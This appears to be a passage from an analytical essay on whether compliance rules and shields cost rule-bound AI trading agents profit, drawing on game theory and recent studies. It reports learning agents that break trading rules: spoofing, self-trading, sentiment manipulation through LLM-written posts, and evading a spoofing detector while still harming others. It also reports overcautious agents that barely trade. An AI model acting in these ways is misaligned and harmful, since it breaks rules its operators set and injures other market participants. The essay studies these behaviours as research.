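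A Lagrange multiplier, λ, sets how heavily the agent is penalised for violations. After each round of training, λ becomes max(0, λ + η(C − d)), where C is the agent's measured violations, d is the amount allowed and η sets the speed of adjustment. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the multiplier rises when the agent exceeds the allowed amount and falls when it stays within it. The paper adds that a single multiplier suits a limit on total violations but not a limit that must hold at every step. A trading cap must hold at every step.

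Even a limit on the total holds only on average. In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026), an agent trained with a limit of one violation per episode sometimes committed three. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe learning methods, counts a policy as safe if its total cost in an episode stays below 25, so an agent could pass while breaking its rule many times.

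The multiplier can also swing back and forth. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Policy Optimization for Provably Fair Order Matching*, describe a cycle in which the agent violates the rule, overcorrects and violates it again. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller from engineering to damp these swings. Rivals that learned at the same time would face an agent that was strict in some rounds and lax in others, so they might be slow to discover its limits. Cheng and colleagues avoid the multiplier's swings by restricting each policy update and adding a safety margin that grows after violations. Their agent matches buyers and sellers on an exchange under fairness rules. It handled 95.9% as many orders as an unconstrained agent and broke the rules 2.5% of the time.

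Only a shield guarantees that the agent keeps a rule every time. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) describes a similar requirement for brokers in the US. Under SEC Rule 15c3-5, firms that give clients access to a market must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits and reject those with an erroneous price or size. Rejecting an order restricts the agent more than trimming it. If the cap is 200 shares and the agent tries to sell 300, a shield that trims the order lets it sell 200, while one that rejects the order lets it sell none.

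Trimming makes the agent easier to predict, because many different requests become the same order. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) analyses shields that replace each forbidden action with the nearest allowed one. The agent's original choices may be spread smoothly over a range, but the corrected action has a nonzero probability of falling exactly on the limit.

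Suppose the agent's intended orders follow a bell curve with a mean of 180 shares and a standard deviation of 40, and the cap is 10% of recent volume, or 200 shares. The cap will reduce about 31% of its orders to exactly 200 shares. If the agent falls behind schedule and its mean rises to 240, that share rises to 84%. A rival that keeps seeing orders for exactly 10% of recent volume can guess that they come from a capped seller. If those orders become more frequent, it can guess that the seller is behind.

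This lump also makes learning harder. Requests for 210, 300 and 800 shares all become orders for 200 and earn the same reward, so the agent gets no hint that 210 was closer to an allowed order. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this can stop learning altogether. The usual remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, which is why Borjigin and He used penalties as well as a shield. With the penalty, the agent learns to propose allowed orders, but many may still be at or just below the cap.

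A shield can move a forbidden order further inside the allowed range, or replace it with one drawn at random from that range, instead of setting it at the limit. Markgraf and colleagues mention both methods. Either would spread out the orders now clustered at 200 shares without loosening the cap, though the agent would sell less in those minutes and might have to catch up later.

An agent can also learn to stay within its limits without a shield. Yıldız and colleagues added a term to the training objective that directly rewards a high probability of compliance. Their agent broke its mandate on only 4.8% of days. On a typical day its holdings were about ten percentage points inside the nearest limit on stocks, bonds or commodities, but they were closer to it when markets were falling or in crisis.

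This agent was predictable in a different way, because most of its changes came when market conditions changed and a new set of limits took effect. While conditions stayed the same, it kept its holdings much steadier than an unconstrained agent did. The typical day-to-day variation in a fund's share of the portfolio was less than 2 percentage points, compared with 9.1 for the unconstrained agent. The mandate required at least 40% in stocks in a rising market and at most 30% in a crisis. An investor that goes straight from one to the other has to sell stocks worth at least a tenth of its portfolio, and a rival that knew the mandate could predict the sale. Yıldız and colleagues' agent was too small to move prices and had no rivals, so they could not test whether anyone would profit from predicting its trades.

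### What compliance has cost in other studies

In other recent studies, compliance costs an agent from almost nothing to more than half of its return. None of these studies includes rivals that learn, so these figures are direct costs too.

Yıldız and colleagues report the highest figure. Between January 2021 and May 2026, their compliant agents earned about 41%, compared with 92% to 116% for the unconstrained ones. Stocks roughly doubled in those years, and the mandate limited how much the compliant agents could hold. The compliant agents also took less risk. On the worst 5% of days, they lost an average of about 1.7%, while the unconstrained agents lost about 3%.

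The mandate did not cause all of the lost return. A simple program that started with equal holdings and adjusted them to fit the current limits earned 58% and never broke a rule. At least 17 percentage points of the gap therefore came from how the compliant agents had learned. The simple program also earned slightly more for the risk it took than the average unconstrained agent.

*Conformal Risk Certificates for Portfolio Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Zarei, MohammadpourAzari and Habibi, 2026) reports a smaller cost in a portfolio of nine US sector funds. A language model read news and company filings, and a filter used its assessment to limit how much the portfolio could lose in a bad scenario. The unfiltered agent earned 12.7% a year and exceeded the limit on about 4% of days. With a filter that acted only when the agent was about to exceed the limit, it earned 11.7% and never exceeded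 it. A filter that adjusted every trade reduced returns more. The one-point difference was not statistically significant, but most investors would care about losing that much each year.

Teaching an agent a rule can lower its return even when the rule hardly matters. In one task in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, which does not study markets, the unconstrained agent almost never did what the rule forbade, yet one way of training an agent to keep the rule lowered its return and made it no safer. In another task, strict compliance lowered the return by about 16%.

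The simplest way to impose a rule on a trader built on a language model is to write it in the instructions. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ReguSim*, tried this with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable and Kimi K3. Between 8% and 12% of the orders these models submitted broke a trading rule, although the simulator blocked those orders. Astra had the lowest violation rate, but it submitted no orders in about 42% of its sessions. A low violation rate can mean that an agent has understood the rules or just that it has traded very little.

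In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) measured how much such controls hinder legitimate trading. They gave Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 legitimate jobs in a simulated market and checked each order before it could trade. One job was to buy 40 lots (units of trade) cheaply. Neither model triggered a misconduct alert, but with a cap on the total size of its waiting orders, Haiku completed about 5 percentage points less of the purchase.

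In the other job, market making, Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions without controls. The controls prevented this but also reduced its trading by about 15%. The cap on total size caused only 9 of the 89 rejected orders. Most of the rest broke a limit on how many different prices the agent could quote at once. A one-sentence reminder about conduct reduced Sonnet's violations with no detectable loss of trading. Haiku, which had rarely broken the rules, traded less after the same reminder and behaved no better.

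Nandi and colleagues warn against taking a lack of alerts as a sign of good conduct. One of their controls limited an agent's waiting orders to twice the quantity normally available at the best price, but the matching alarm went off only at three times that quantity, so it could never sound, whatever the agent was trying to do. Borjigin and He's finding of zero violations is similar, because the shield would have prevented violations under any policy.

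With simple scripted traders, the effect of the cap again depended on how tight it was. When the cap was twice the normal quantity, the share of orders that two execution programs completed changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. When the cap equaled the normal quantity, those shares fell by 20 and 8 points, and the larger market makers could hardly trade at all. But trading less did not always reduce profit. Under the looser cap, a patient market maker lost 31% of its volume with no detectable change in its profit.

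## The case that being bound can be an advantage

On the third view, a rule can raise an agent's profit, because rivals who know about the limit may change their behaviour in a way that benefits the agent. This happened in the two-action game described earlier, where a limit on the agent's better action raised its payoff from 2 to 3.4. That game was built to show this effect, but standard models of competing firms also produce it with some rules and produce the opposite effect with others.

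### Binding oneself

The idea of commitment comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that it occurred to him in graduate school. He expressed it as the paradox that in bargaining "weakness is often strength".

Suppose a fund wants to buy a block of shares that it values at 110 each, and the holder would accept anything above 100. Any price in between suits both sides, so they bargain and might settle at 105. If the fund's compliance rules forbid it to pay more than 102, and the holder knows this, the holder must choose between selling at 102 and keeping the shares. It sells, and the fund saves 3 a share. But if the holder needed at least 104, the same rule would prevent a sale that both sides wanted.

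Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, study two-player games in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, which may be a random mix of actions, and the rival then chooses a best response. They prove that the leader does at least as well as in some equilibrium of the game in which both choose at once. The leader can always commit to its strategy from an equilibrium, and the rival's strategy from that equilibrium is then a best response for the rival. The leader commits to something else only if it does better that way. The guarantee does not cover every equilibrium because the rival may have several equally good responses and may pick one that is bad for the leader.

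The theorem applies to a leader that chooses its own commitment. Regulators write compliance rules to protect other traders, not to raise the agent's profit, so the rules may bind the agent to a commitment it would never have chosen. In matching pennies, a free leader would commit to showing heads half the time and lose nothing. The 70% rule is also a commitment, but under it the agent loses 0.4 a round.

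### Two firms that compete on quantity

Suppose two firms sell the same product and each chooses how much to supply. If they supply q₁ and q₂, the price is 100 − q₁ − q₂, and each unit costs 10 to make. Firm 1 earns (90 − q₁ − q₂)q₁, so its best response is to supply 45 − q₂/2. In equilibrium each firm supplies 30, the price is 40, and each earns 900.

Now a rule caps firm 1 at 20 units. If the rival stays at 30, the price rises to 50 and firm 1 earns 800, so the direct cost is 100. But the rival's best response is now 35, which lowers the price to 45 and firm 1's earnings to 700, a response loss of another 100. An unconstrained firm at the equilibrium has no response loss, so all of the second 100 is exploitation due to the rule.

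The rival's profit ends up at 1,225, but it gets most of its gain without adapting. Its profit rises from 900 to 1,200 as soon as the cap takes effect, because the price goes up. Expanding its output to 35 adds only 25 more and costs firm 1 four times as much. A rival that learns from noisy profits might take a long time to notice a 2% improvement.

A duty to supply has the opposite effect. If firm 1 must supply at least 45 units and the rival stays at 30, the price drops to 25 and firm 1 earns 675, a direct cost of 225. The rival's best response is to cut its output to 22.5. The price then rises to 32.5, and firm 1 earns 1,012.5, 112.5 more than with no rule. Its response loss is −337.5. The rival's profit falls to about 506.

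More generally, if a rule fixes firm 1's output at K units and the rival adapts, firm 1 earns K(45 − K/2). This equals 900 when K is 30 or 60 and is highest when K is 45. So any cap below 30 hurts the firm, a duty to supply between 30 and 60 helps it, and a duty to supply more than 60 hurts it.

The duty works because firm 1 can't get out of it. Once the rival has cut back to 22.5, firm 1 would like to cut its own supply to 33.75 and earn about 1,139. A rival that expected this would not have cut back so far.

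Rigid rules also work better in some market conditions than in others. If demand weakens so that the price is 60 − q₁ − q₂, two unconstrained firms would earn about 278 each. But if firm 1 still had to supply 45 units, it would earn only 112.5, even after its rival cut supply to 2.5 units.

### Two firms that compete on price

Many firms set prices and let customers decide how much to buy. Suppose two firms sell similar but not identical products that cost nothing to make. Firm 1 sells 100 − 2p₁ + p₂ units, where p₁ is its own price and p₂ is its rival's, and the rival's sales follow the same formula with the prices swapped. Firm 1's best response is to charge 25 + p₂/4. In equilibrium, each firm charges 33.33 and earns about 2,222.

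A rule that forbids firm 1 to charge less than 36 costs it about 14 if the rival doesn't react. But the rival no longer has to compete with such a low price, so its best response is to raise its own price to 34. That brings firm 1 more customers, and it earns 2,232, about 10 more than with no rule. The rival does even better, earning 2,312. Both gains come from buyers, who now pay higher prices to both firms.

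A ceiling of 30 on firm 1's price instead lowers both firms' profits. The rival cuts its price to 32.5 to keep its customers, and profit falls to 2,175 for firm 1 and 2,112.5 for the rival.

| Rule on firm 1 | Firm 1's profit if the rival stays put | Firm 1's profit once the rival adapts | Rival's profit once it adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Competing on quantity** | | | |
| None | 900 | 900 | 900 |
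| Supply at most 20 | 800 | 700 | 1,225 |
| Supply at least 45 | 675 | 1,012.5 | 506 |
| **Competing on price** | | | |
| None | 2,222 | 2,222 | 2,222 |
| Charge at least 36 | 2,208 | 2,232 | 2,312 |
| Charge at most 30 | 2,200 | 2,175 | 2,112.5 |

Here too, whether firm 1 earns more than its rival is a poor guide to whether the rule helps it. Firm 1 gains from the price floor but earns less than its rival, and it loses from the ceiling but earns more.

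The gains from a price floor are small, and setting the floor slightly too high eliminates them. The best floor for firm 1 is about 35.7, and any floor above 38.1 leaves it worse off than having no rule. With a floor of 40, it earns 2,200 while the rival earns 2,450.

### Which rules help

The outcome in both markets depends on how the rival responds to a more or less aggressive competitor. A firm is more aggressive if it supplies more or charges less. Economists call the firms' choices strategic substitutes if a firm does best to become less aggressive when its competitor becomes more aggressive, as in the quantity example, and strategic complements if it does best to become more aggressive too, as in the price example.

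Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, in *Multimarket Oligopoly*, used the distinction between strategic substitutes and strategic complements to study firms that sell in two markets, where an action in one changes the firm's costs in the other. They found that whether aggression in the first market gives the firm a strategic advantage or disadvantage in the second depends partly on which of the two cases applies. For a rule-bound firm, this implies that a rule requiring aggression tends to help with substitutes and a rule requiring restraint tends to help with complements, as long as the rule doesn't go too far.

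A little calculus shows why. Let V(a, b) be the agent's profit when it takes action a and the rival takes action b, and let b(a) be the rival's best response. If a rule moves a slightly, the agent's profit changes at the rate

dV/da = ∂V/∂a + (∂V/∂b) · b′(a).

The first term is the direct effect of the rule, and the second is the effect of the rival's response. At an equilibrium the first term is zero, because the agent was already choosing its best action. If a rule forces only a small change, the rival's response therefore matters far more than the direct effect.

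This weakens the evidence for the second view, that keeping the rules costs little. Suppose firm 1 in the quantity example is capped at 29 units, just below its usual 30. If the rival doesn't change its output, firm 1 earns 899, which is 1 less than without the cap. Once the rival expands to 30.5, firm 1 earns 884.5, which is 15.5 less. A test against rivals that never learn would therefore miss more than nine tenths of the cost. If firm 1 instead had a duty to supply 31 units, the same test would show a small loss, although firm 1 gains once the rival adjusts.

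Firms can also create such commitments through how they pay their managers. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) model two firms whose owners want profit but leave daily decisions to managers. Each owner first picks a weight α, and its manager then maximises α × profit + (1 − α) × sales. Each manager knows how the other is paid. A manager with a weight below 1 treats costs as lower than they are, so it sells more aggressively.

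When the firms compete on quantity, both owners choose a weight below 1. An owner who did this alone could get the 1,012.5 that firm 1 earned under its duty to supply 45, but the other owner has the same incentive. With the costs and demand of the quantity example, Fershtman and Judd's formulas give 36 units and a profit of 648 for each firm, compared with 900 if both managers had maximised profit. A rule that helps one firm can therefore hurt both when it binds both. If both firms had a duty to supply 45, the price would fall to 10 and neither would make any profit.

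When the firms compete on price, both owners choose a weight above 1, which makes their managers less aggressive. Prices rise towards the monopoly level, and both firms earn more. A price floor of 36 on both firms would have a similar effect, raising each firm's profit to 2,304. Regulators would normally try to prevent this outcome, so the profit an agent gains from its rule in this way is not evidence that the rule works well.

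Fershtman and Judd also prove that when firms compete on quantity, owners stop distorting their managers' incentives as the number of firms grows very large. These commitments therefore matter most in markets with a few large competitors, such as dealers in a thinly traded bond.

They also describe an advantage of being rigid. A manager whose contract fixes the quantity doesn't react to the other firm, so the other owner can't gain by making its own manager more aggressive. In the quantity example, if the rival commits to 45 units, a flexible firm 1 cuts its output to 22.5 and earns about 506. If firm 1 must supply at least 30 units, the rival would earn only 675 by supplying 45, less than the 900 it gets by staying at 30. The rule doesn't reduce firm 1's profit at the equilibrium, and it removes the rival's incentive to commit to 45 units.

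Some compliance rules resemble those in the examples. A limit on how much a dealer may trade is like the cap on quantity, a market maker's obligation to keep offering prices is like the duty to supply, and a rule against selling too far below the market price is a kind of price floor. But the seller with 100,000 shares needs other traders to take the opposite side of its order. It isn't competing for customers, so a different theory is more useful.

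### Announcing an order in advance

Traders who have to sell usually hide it because they fear the predatory trading that Brunnermeier and Pedersen describe. Others announce the order first, a practice called sunshine trading. *Sunshine Trading and Financial Market Equilibrium* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 1991) showed that this typically lowers the trading costs of those who announce.

One reason is that the announcement can show that the seller has no private information. Suppose ten traders each want to sell one share. Five know that their shares are worth only 98. The other five just need cash, and their shares are worth 100 on average. Buyers who can't tell the sellers apart offer everyone 99. If two of the traders who need cash can prove it, they get 100. Five of the remaining eight have bad news, so buyers offer those eight only 98.75. The two who announce gain 1 each, and the other eight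 lose 0.25 each, including the three who also need cash but kept quiet.

The other reason is that an announcement gives buyers time to prepare. Traders who have to pay a fixed cost to take part in a market, for example to move money or staff, will come only when they expect enough business. Barone and Lillo (2026) explain in *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade* that in this version of Admati and Pfleiderer's theory, an announcement can attract more buyers when taking part is expensive, but can attract fewer when it is cheap.

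Announcing a sale would not help if traders with bad news could announce too and get the same price. Admati and Pfleiderer argue that announcing suits those traders less, because they would have to sell slowly and in public, and their information might get out before they finished. A participation cap also forces an agent to sell slowly, so other traders have a little less reason to suspect that it is selling on bad news. This is weak evidence, though, since a capped agent can still have information that will stay private for weeks. A ban on spoofing gives other traders reason to believe that the agent's orders are genuine, but not that the agent is uninformed.

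Barone and Lillo tested the theory on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange where traders can choose to make a large order public before it starts. Announced orders moved the price about 10 basis points less than comparable hidden ones. But the traders chose which orders to announce, and may have picked those they had the least reason to hide. Barone and Lillo point out that their results don't show what would happen if disclosure were compulsory. For the same reason, the results may not apply to an agent that didn't choose its limits.

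### Predators or buyers

Announcing a sale can attract buyers or predatory traders, depending on the market. Schoeneborn and Schied (2007), in *Liquidation in the Face of Adversity*, modelled a seller who has to finish quickly while competitors who know about the sale can trade for longer. They found that the competitors' best policy depends on how trades affect the price, how many competitors there are and how much longer they can trade.

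In the earlier table, each sale moved the price permanently, and a rival that sold first cost the seller $2,000. Suppose instead that the price recovers fully after each period. The seller sells 20,000 shares in one period, every 10,000 shares sold lower that period's price by 10 cents, and the price starts at 100.00. With no rival, the seller gets 99.80 per share. A rival that can trade in both that period and the next makes the most by buying 5,000 shares in the first and selling them in the second. Its buying raises the seller's price to 99.85, which earns the seller an extra $1,000. The rival pays 99.85 per share, sells at 99.95 and makes $500.

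The seller does even better when more rivals know about the sale. If nine know, each buys 1,000 shares, and the seller gets $99.89 a share, or $1,800 more in total than if it had sold in secret. The rivals make only $20 each, because they compete for the same shares. But a rival that had to close its position before the price recovered would have no reason to buy.

A seller should therefore announce its order where prices recover quickly and many competitors have time to wait, and keep it secret where trades move prices permanently and a few competitors could trade ahead. *Optimal Execution in a Multiplayer Model of Transient Price Impact* (2016) notes another of Schoeneborn and Schied's results, that a seller can sometimes do better by finishing sooner, but a volume cap may prevent the seller from doing so.

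A rule and an announcement also give other traders different information. An announcement includes the size and direction of an order, and buyers need to know both to prepare. A known cap reveals only the agent's maximum trading rate. The agent gets the benefits of sunshine trading only if it also announces its orders.

### Rivals must see the limit and believe it

A commitment has no effect on rivals who don't know about it. If the rival in the quantity example never learns that firm 1 must supply 45 units, it stays at 30, and firm 1 earns 675 instead of 1,012.5.

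A commitment may stop being an advantage if the rival sees it even slightly unclearly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that a player who moves first loses all of its advantage when the other player sees its move with even a little noise. Suppose firm 1 is free to choose its supply and the rival gets an occasionally wrong report of that choice. If the rival is certain that firm 1 will supply 45, it treats any other report as an error and supplies 22.5 regardless. Firm 1 can then earn more by cutting its supply to 33.75. The rival can work this out, so it never expects 45, and both firms end up at 30.

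Charging the rival a small cost to see the leader's action has the same effect. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, show that in many standard games, payoffs are then the same as if the rival couldn't see the action at all. If the rival is sure what the leader will do, it has no reason to pay to check, so the leader has no reason to keep its word.

Later work casts doubt on how far Bagwell's result applies. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, show that the result depends on ruling out equilibria in which players choose at random. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports a laboratory experiment in which people played four versions of a game like Bagwell's that differed in signal quality. The behavior of experienced players did not support his prediction.

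A better reason to think that rule-bound agents escape the problem is that they can't break their rules. Bagwell's leader can secretly do something else each time it moves, but an agent behind a shield can't cut its supply from 45 to 33.75, however profitable that would be. The rival therefore only has to know that the shield is there. Similarly, a regulator's rule is more believable than a firm's own promise because the firm can't drop the rule when it becomes inconvenient. But since the agent doesn't choose the rule, the commitment may be a bad one.

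A firm could still switch its shield off, as Borjigin and He did in one of their tests. If the firm can do this in secret, the rival again has to work out whether the firm would gain by it.

A rival that learns by trial and error doesn't need to believe that firm 1 will keep supplying 45 units. If firm 1 does keep supplying them, the rival will eventually find that it earns most by supplying 22.5. Fershtman and Judd similarly assume that managers who compete repeatedly would learn one another's true incentives. But firm 1 loses 225 a round until the rival adjusts and gains only 112.5 a round afterwards. If the rival took 1,000 rounds to adjust, firm 1 would need another 2,000 to make up the loss.

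### Would published proofs of compliance help?

A firm could shorten that wait by publishing the zero-knowledge proofs that Borjigin and He propose. Rivals would then no longer have to infer the rule from noisy prices or take the firm's word for it.

Such a proof would cover trades the firm has already made, whereas a commitment concerns what it will do next. If the proof is published after the market closes, rivals can't use it to check that the shield is working during trading. A long record of daily proofs would give them more reason to expect the firm to comply the next day, especially if breaking the rule brought a large fine. A proof published before trading starts, showing that the firm is running a particular shield, would come closer to a commitment, provided the firm couldn't send orders by another route.

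Rivals would also have to check the proofs. Checking might cost little, but in Morgan and Vardy's model even a small cost removes the benefit of commitment. A regulator could largely solve this by checking every proof and publishing the result.

Letting rivals know about a constraint also helps only if the firm gains when they adapt to it. In the quantity example, a firm with a duty to supply 45 gains 337.5 when the rival learns of the duty and adapts, so it should publish the duty. A firm with a cap of 20 loses 100 when the rival adapts, so it should prove its compliance only to the regulator. For the seller with 100,000 shares, a public proof would help predators without giving potential buyers the details they need to prepare.

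## Whether learning rivals find and use the weakness

If a firm doesn't disclose its rules, rivals have to discover them from their own profits and losses. Borjigin and He proposed testing whether rivals can do this by training rule-bound and unconstrained agents in one simulated market, but no such experiment seems to have been published. Researchers have instead trained profit-seeking agents alongside traders that are predictable for other reasons, such as a seller on a fixed schedule or a program that always reacts to waiting orders in the same way. The profit-seeking agents usually found a way to profit. It is less clear how much of that profit came from the predictable traders, none of which were bound by a compliance rule.

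### A rival's response to a fixed schedule

Bao and Liu (2019), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Liquidation Strategy Analysis*, simulated two sellers of the same stock. Each had to sell 500,000 shares within 60 days, trading once a day. One sold the same amount every day, about 8,300 shares. The other learned by trial and error over 10,000 practice runs. Its reward took into account the cost of selling and the risk of holding shares while the price moved. It could see past prices, the time remaining and how many shares it had left, but not how many the other seller had left.

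The learner took about 20 days to sell when it trained alone, but sold everything in the first two days when the steady seller was in the market. Bao and Liu conclude that it had learned to sell early and leave the other seller to bear the fall in price.

They don't report what the steady seller lost, but their market settings allow an estimate. Selling the learner's 500,000 shares permanently lowers the price by 12.5 cents, however quickly it sells them. If it sells them in two days instead of evenly over 20, the steady seller has to accept the lower price sooner, which costs it a little over $9,000 on shares worth $25 million.

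Selling quickly cost the learner far more than it saved. A day's selling also temporarily lowers that day's price, which under the same settings costs the learner about $310,000 if it sells over two days and about $31,000 over 20. The steady seller's trades would have cost it only about $10,000 in permanent price falls over the longer period. Selling faster does reduce risk, but the learner had already weighed that risk when it chose 20 days on its own, so the two-day sale looks more like a training failure than a best response.

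The learner changed its behaviour when a predictable competitor arrived, and probably cost that competitor a little money, but it doesn't seem to have profited. Bao and Liu did not train it against a less predictable seller, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the fixed schedule mattered.

### Learning to spoof

*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) recorded the profits of everyone in the market, so it shows who lost money. The simulation included 500 value investors and 500 traders that placed random orders around a private estimate of the stock's worth. It also included ten fast traders, here called order-book readers, which predicted the next price move from the buy and sell orders waiting on the exchange. All of these traders followed fixed rules, and none spoofed.

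Byrd then added a Q-learning trader, which keeps a running estimate of how much each action is worth in each situation. The trader's only inputs were a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it held shares and whether any of its orders were still waiting. Its six actions included buying at once, offering to buy slightly below the market price, selling, and cancelling its orders. Each action is legal on its own, and Byrd gave the trader no goal except profit.

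After ten simulated days of training, the learning agent was spoofing. In a typical spoof, a trader that already owns shares places large buy orders just below the best price. Traders that read the order book take these orders as a sign of demand and bid the price up. The spoofer then sells its shares at the higher price and cancels the buy orders.

Byrd compared this agent with three others. A restricted version could only buy at once, sell or do nothing, so it could not spoof. The other two had all six actions but used a spoofing detector, a neural network that gave each sequence of 20 orders and cancellations a score between 0 and 1. A high score reduced the reward for a profitable sale in one version and made the agent less likely to choose the suspicious action in the other. The table shows average daily profits in dollars.

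| Version of the learning agent | Its own profit | Typical order-book reader | Fastest order-book reader | Value investor | Random trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 405 | −1,776 | 2,123 | −32 | 59 |
| Free to spoof | 61,764 | −756,587 | −214,718 | 3,413 | 10,510 |
| Detector lowers reward | 19,987 | −86,130 | −10,882 | 263 | 1,268 |
| Detector steers choices | 21,871 | −83,964 | −12,070 | 227 | 1,263 |

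The $61,764 figure comes from tests in which the agent's waiting orders were for 2,500 shares. The agent earned more, $120,997 a day, with orders of 1,500 shares. Larger orders misled the readers more, but the agent occasionally had very large losses, which Byrd thinks happened when someone accepted one of its fake orders.

The gap between $61,764 and $405 is a direct cost of the restriction, not a measure of how far the restricted agent was exploited, because Byrd tested the two agents separately in the same market and the other traders could not learn. The gap also overstates the cost of a ban on spoofing, because the restricted agent could not place or cancel waiting orders, and honest traders do both. The detector-guided agents could do both, and they earned about $40,000 a day less than the free agent. But the detector only discouraged spoofing, so they were not fully bound by a rule.

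An agent with a low detector score could still do harm. The guided agents averaged 0.04 and 0.07, compared with 0.76 for the free agent, yet a typical order-book reader lost almost 50 times as much trading alongside them as alongside the restricted agent. They may have misled the readers in ways the detector didn't detect, or their genuine waiting orders may have had the same effect.

### Who paid the spoofer

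The ten order-book readers together lost about $7 million a day because of the free agent's spoofing. The free agent gained less than 1% of that, and nearly all the rest went to the 1,000 traders that ignored the order book. Measuring only the free agent's profit would therefore have understated the readers' losses by a factor of more than 100.

The other traders may have gained simply because the misled readers traded with everyone else at bad prices. Byrd suggests instead that the readers had been exploiting the other traders and no longer could, but the readers as a group lost about $14,000 a day even when they traded alongside the restricted agent.

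All 1,010 traders other than the spoofer obeyed the law. The 1,000 that ignored waiting orders made money, while the 10 that reacted to them in a fixed way lost heavily. A faster connection gave some protection. When the spoofer's orders were for only 750 shares, the fastest of the 10 made $63,851 a day, more than the spoofer's $23,644, while the other nine lost about $119,000 each. The spoofer therefore seems to have exploited predictable reactions, since obeying the law did not by itself make a trader lose money.

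A ban on spoofing limits the orders an agent sends and doesn't oblige it to believe anyone else's, but some compliance rules do create predictable reactions. Agents under a volume cap or a price collar resemble Byrd's readers in one way, because rivals can move the limits they have to follow. The readers were still worse off than most rule-bound agents, because they could not stop trusting the order book even after losing money on it every day. Traders that can learn might give it less weight, a possibility that equilibrium studies of spoofing examine.

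A later experiment gave a learner another way to influence a trader that reacted mechanically, through social media posts. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, replayed real order data for nine US-listed securities and added two traders. One read posts about once a minute, bought if most were positive and sold if most were negative. The other, the learner, chose how many shares to trade and how positive or negative to sound, and a language model wrote a post in that tone.

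Nobody told the learner what its tone setting did. When its posts reached the other trader, its average daily profit rose by about $270 (50%), from about $533 to $803. The post-reading trader's loss grew by about $2.45 (14%), from about $17.30 to $19.75. If the learner earned the extra profit by moving prices, almost all of it came from the replayed orders of past traders, which could not react to anything.

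Either change could be due to chance. Byrd ran 180 trials of each setup, and if the trials are independent, the standard error of the $270 gain is about $200. He also tested the learner on the same hour of data it had trained on. In earlier tests on fresh data, without the posts, a learner of the same kind made an average of only $20. The post-reading trader had lost more, about $28 a day, when the learner began trading in the same market without posting.

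### Was predictability the cause?

A learner can profit beside a predictable trader for reasons unrelated to predictability, such as better information. In *Reinforcement Learning in Simulated Financial Markets*, a project at MIT, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a learner to trade against a market maker that set its prices by formula. The market maker raised its prices after other traders had been net buyers, lowered them after net selling, and adjusted them to keep its holdings near their starting level. The learner received a fairly accurate private estimate of the asset's final payout, while the market maker's estimate was much rougher.

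Over 3,000 practice episodes, the learner's average reward rose and settled at a positive level. In one test episode that Liu and colleagues illustrate, it made about 30% on its starting capital. It also learned to trade less than the maximum when the price was very far from its own estimate, apparently to avoid moving the price against itself too soon.

The trader seems to be exploiting a mechanical rule, but an informed trader would expect to profit from a less informed one anyway. When Liu and colleagues replaced the mechanical market maker with two that learned, the informed trader still made a profit in the test they show, and the two market makers earned very little. They give no figures for comparing the trader's profits in the two markets. A cleaner test would remove the learner's private estimate and check whether the learner could still profit from the formula alone.

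Another possible source of profit is the way the simulation sets prices. Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, put one large trader in a market with 20,000 small ones that tended to buy after prices rose and sell after they fell. They trained the large trader by evolutionary search, which tries many variants of a policy and builds on the most profitable. The large trader learned to repeat a cycle of about 222 days in which it bought shares, pushed the price up, sold gradually and waited for the price to return to normal. It made a profit in all 20 test runs, averaging 37.7% over 2,000 trading days.

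The large trader may have exploited the price formula more than it exploited the other traders, including the herding traders, who followed a fixed, predictable rule. When Zhou and colleagues removed the herding traders' demand from a simplified mathematical version of the market, the price cycles were almost as large as before, 2.17% instead of 2.27%. The cycles vanished when the price moved in proportion to order size instead of its square root.

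The same study provides some evidence that a predictable agent may be just as vulnerable to a rival that keeps the rules as to one that breaks them. The large trader could trade with itself to push the price up, which is illegal in real markets, but this added nothing to its profit. When Zhou and colleagues switched off the effect of these trades on the price without retraining the trader, its average return went from 36.7% to 39.7%, a difference within the normal variation between runs.

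### Learning from noisy profits

Unlike the rival in the model of Moallemi and colleagues, a real rival has to work out from noisy profits how trades move the price. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) tested how well a learner does this in a market designed to allow a profitable manipulation (*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*).

In their market, an order's permanent effect on the price grows much more slowly than its size. In a simpler version where the effect grew with the square root of the order, 25 separate purchases of one share would raise the price by 25 steps, but a single sale of 25 shares would lower it by only five. A trader could therefore profit by buying slowly and selling all the shares at once, as long as the temporary cost of the large sale was not too high.

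The learner had 21 chances to trade and had to finish with no shares. It started with no information about the price formula, but after 500 practice episodes it had learned to buy in the first 20 steps and sell everything in the last. Tsaknaki and colleagues then ran the trained policy 1,000 times at each of three levels of price volatility. It made a statistically significant profit at the low and middle levels but not at the high one.

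They compared the learner with a program that knew the correct form of the price formula but had to estimate its numbers from sample trades. At the middle level of volatility, the program lost money on average with 500 samples, and it made less than the learner even with 5,000. At the low level, the program did better than the learner with 5,000 samples. So a rival doesn't necessarily need to understand a market, or a competitor's rule, to make money from it.

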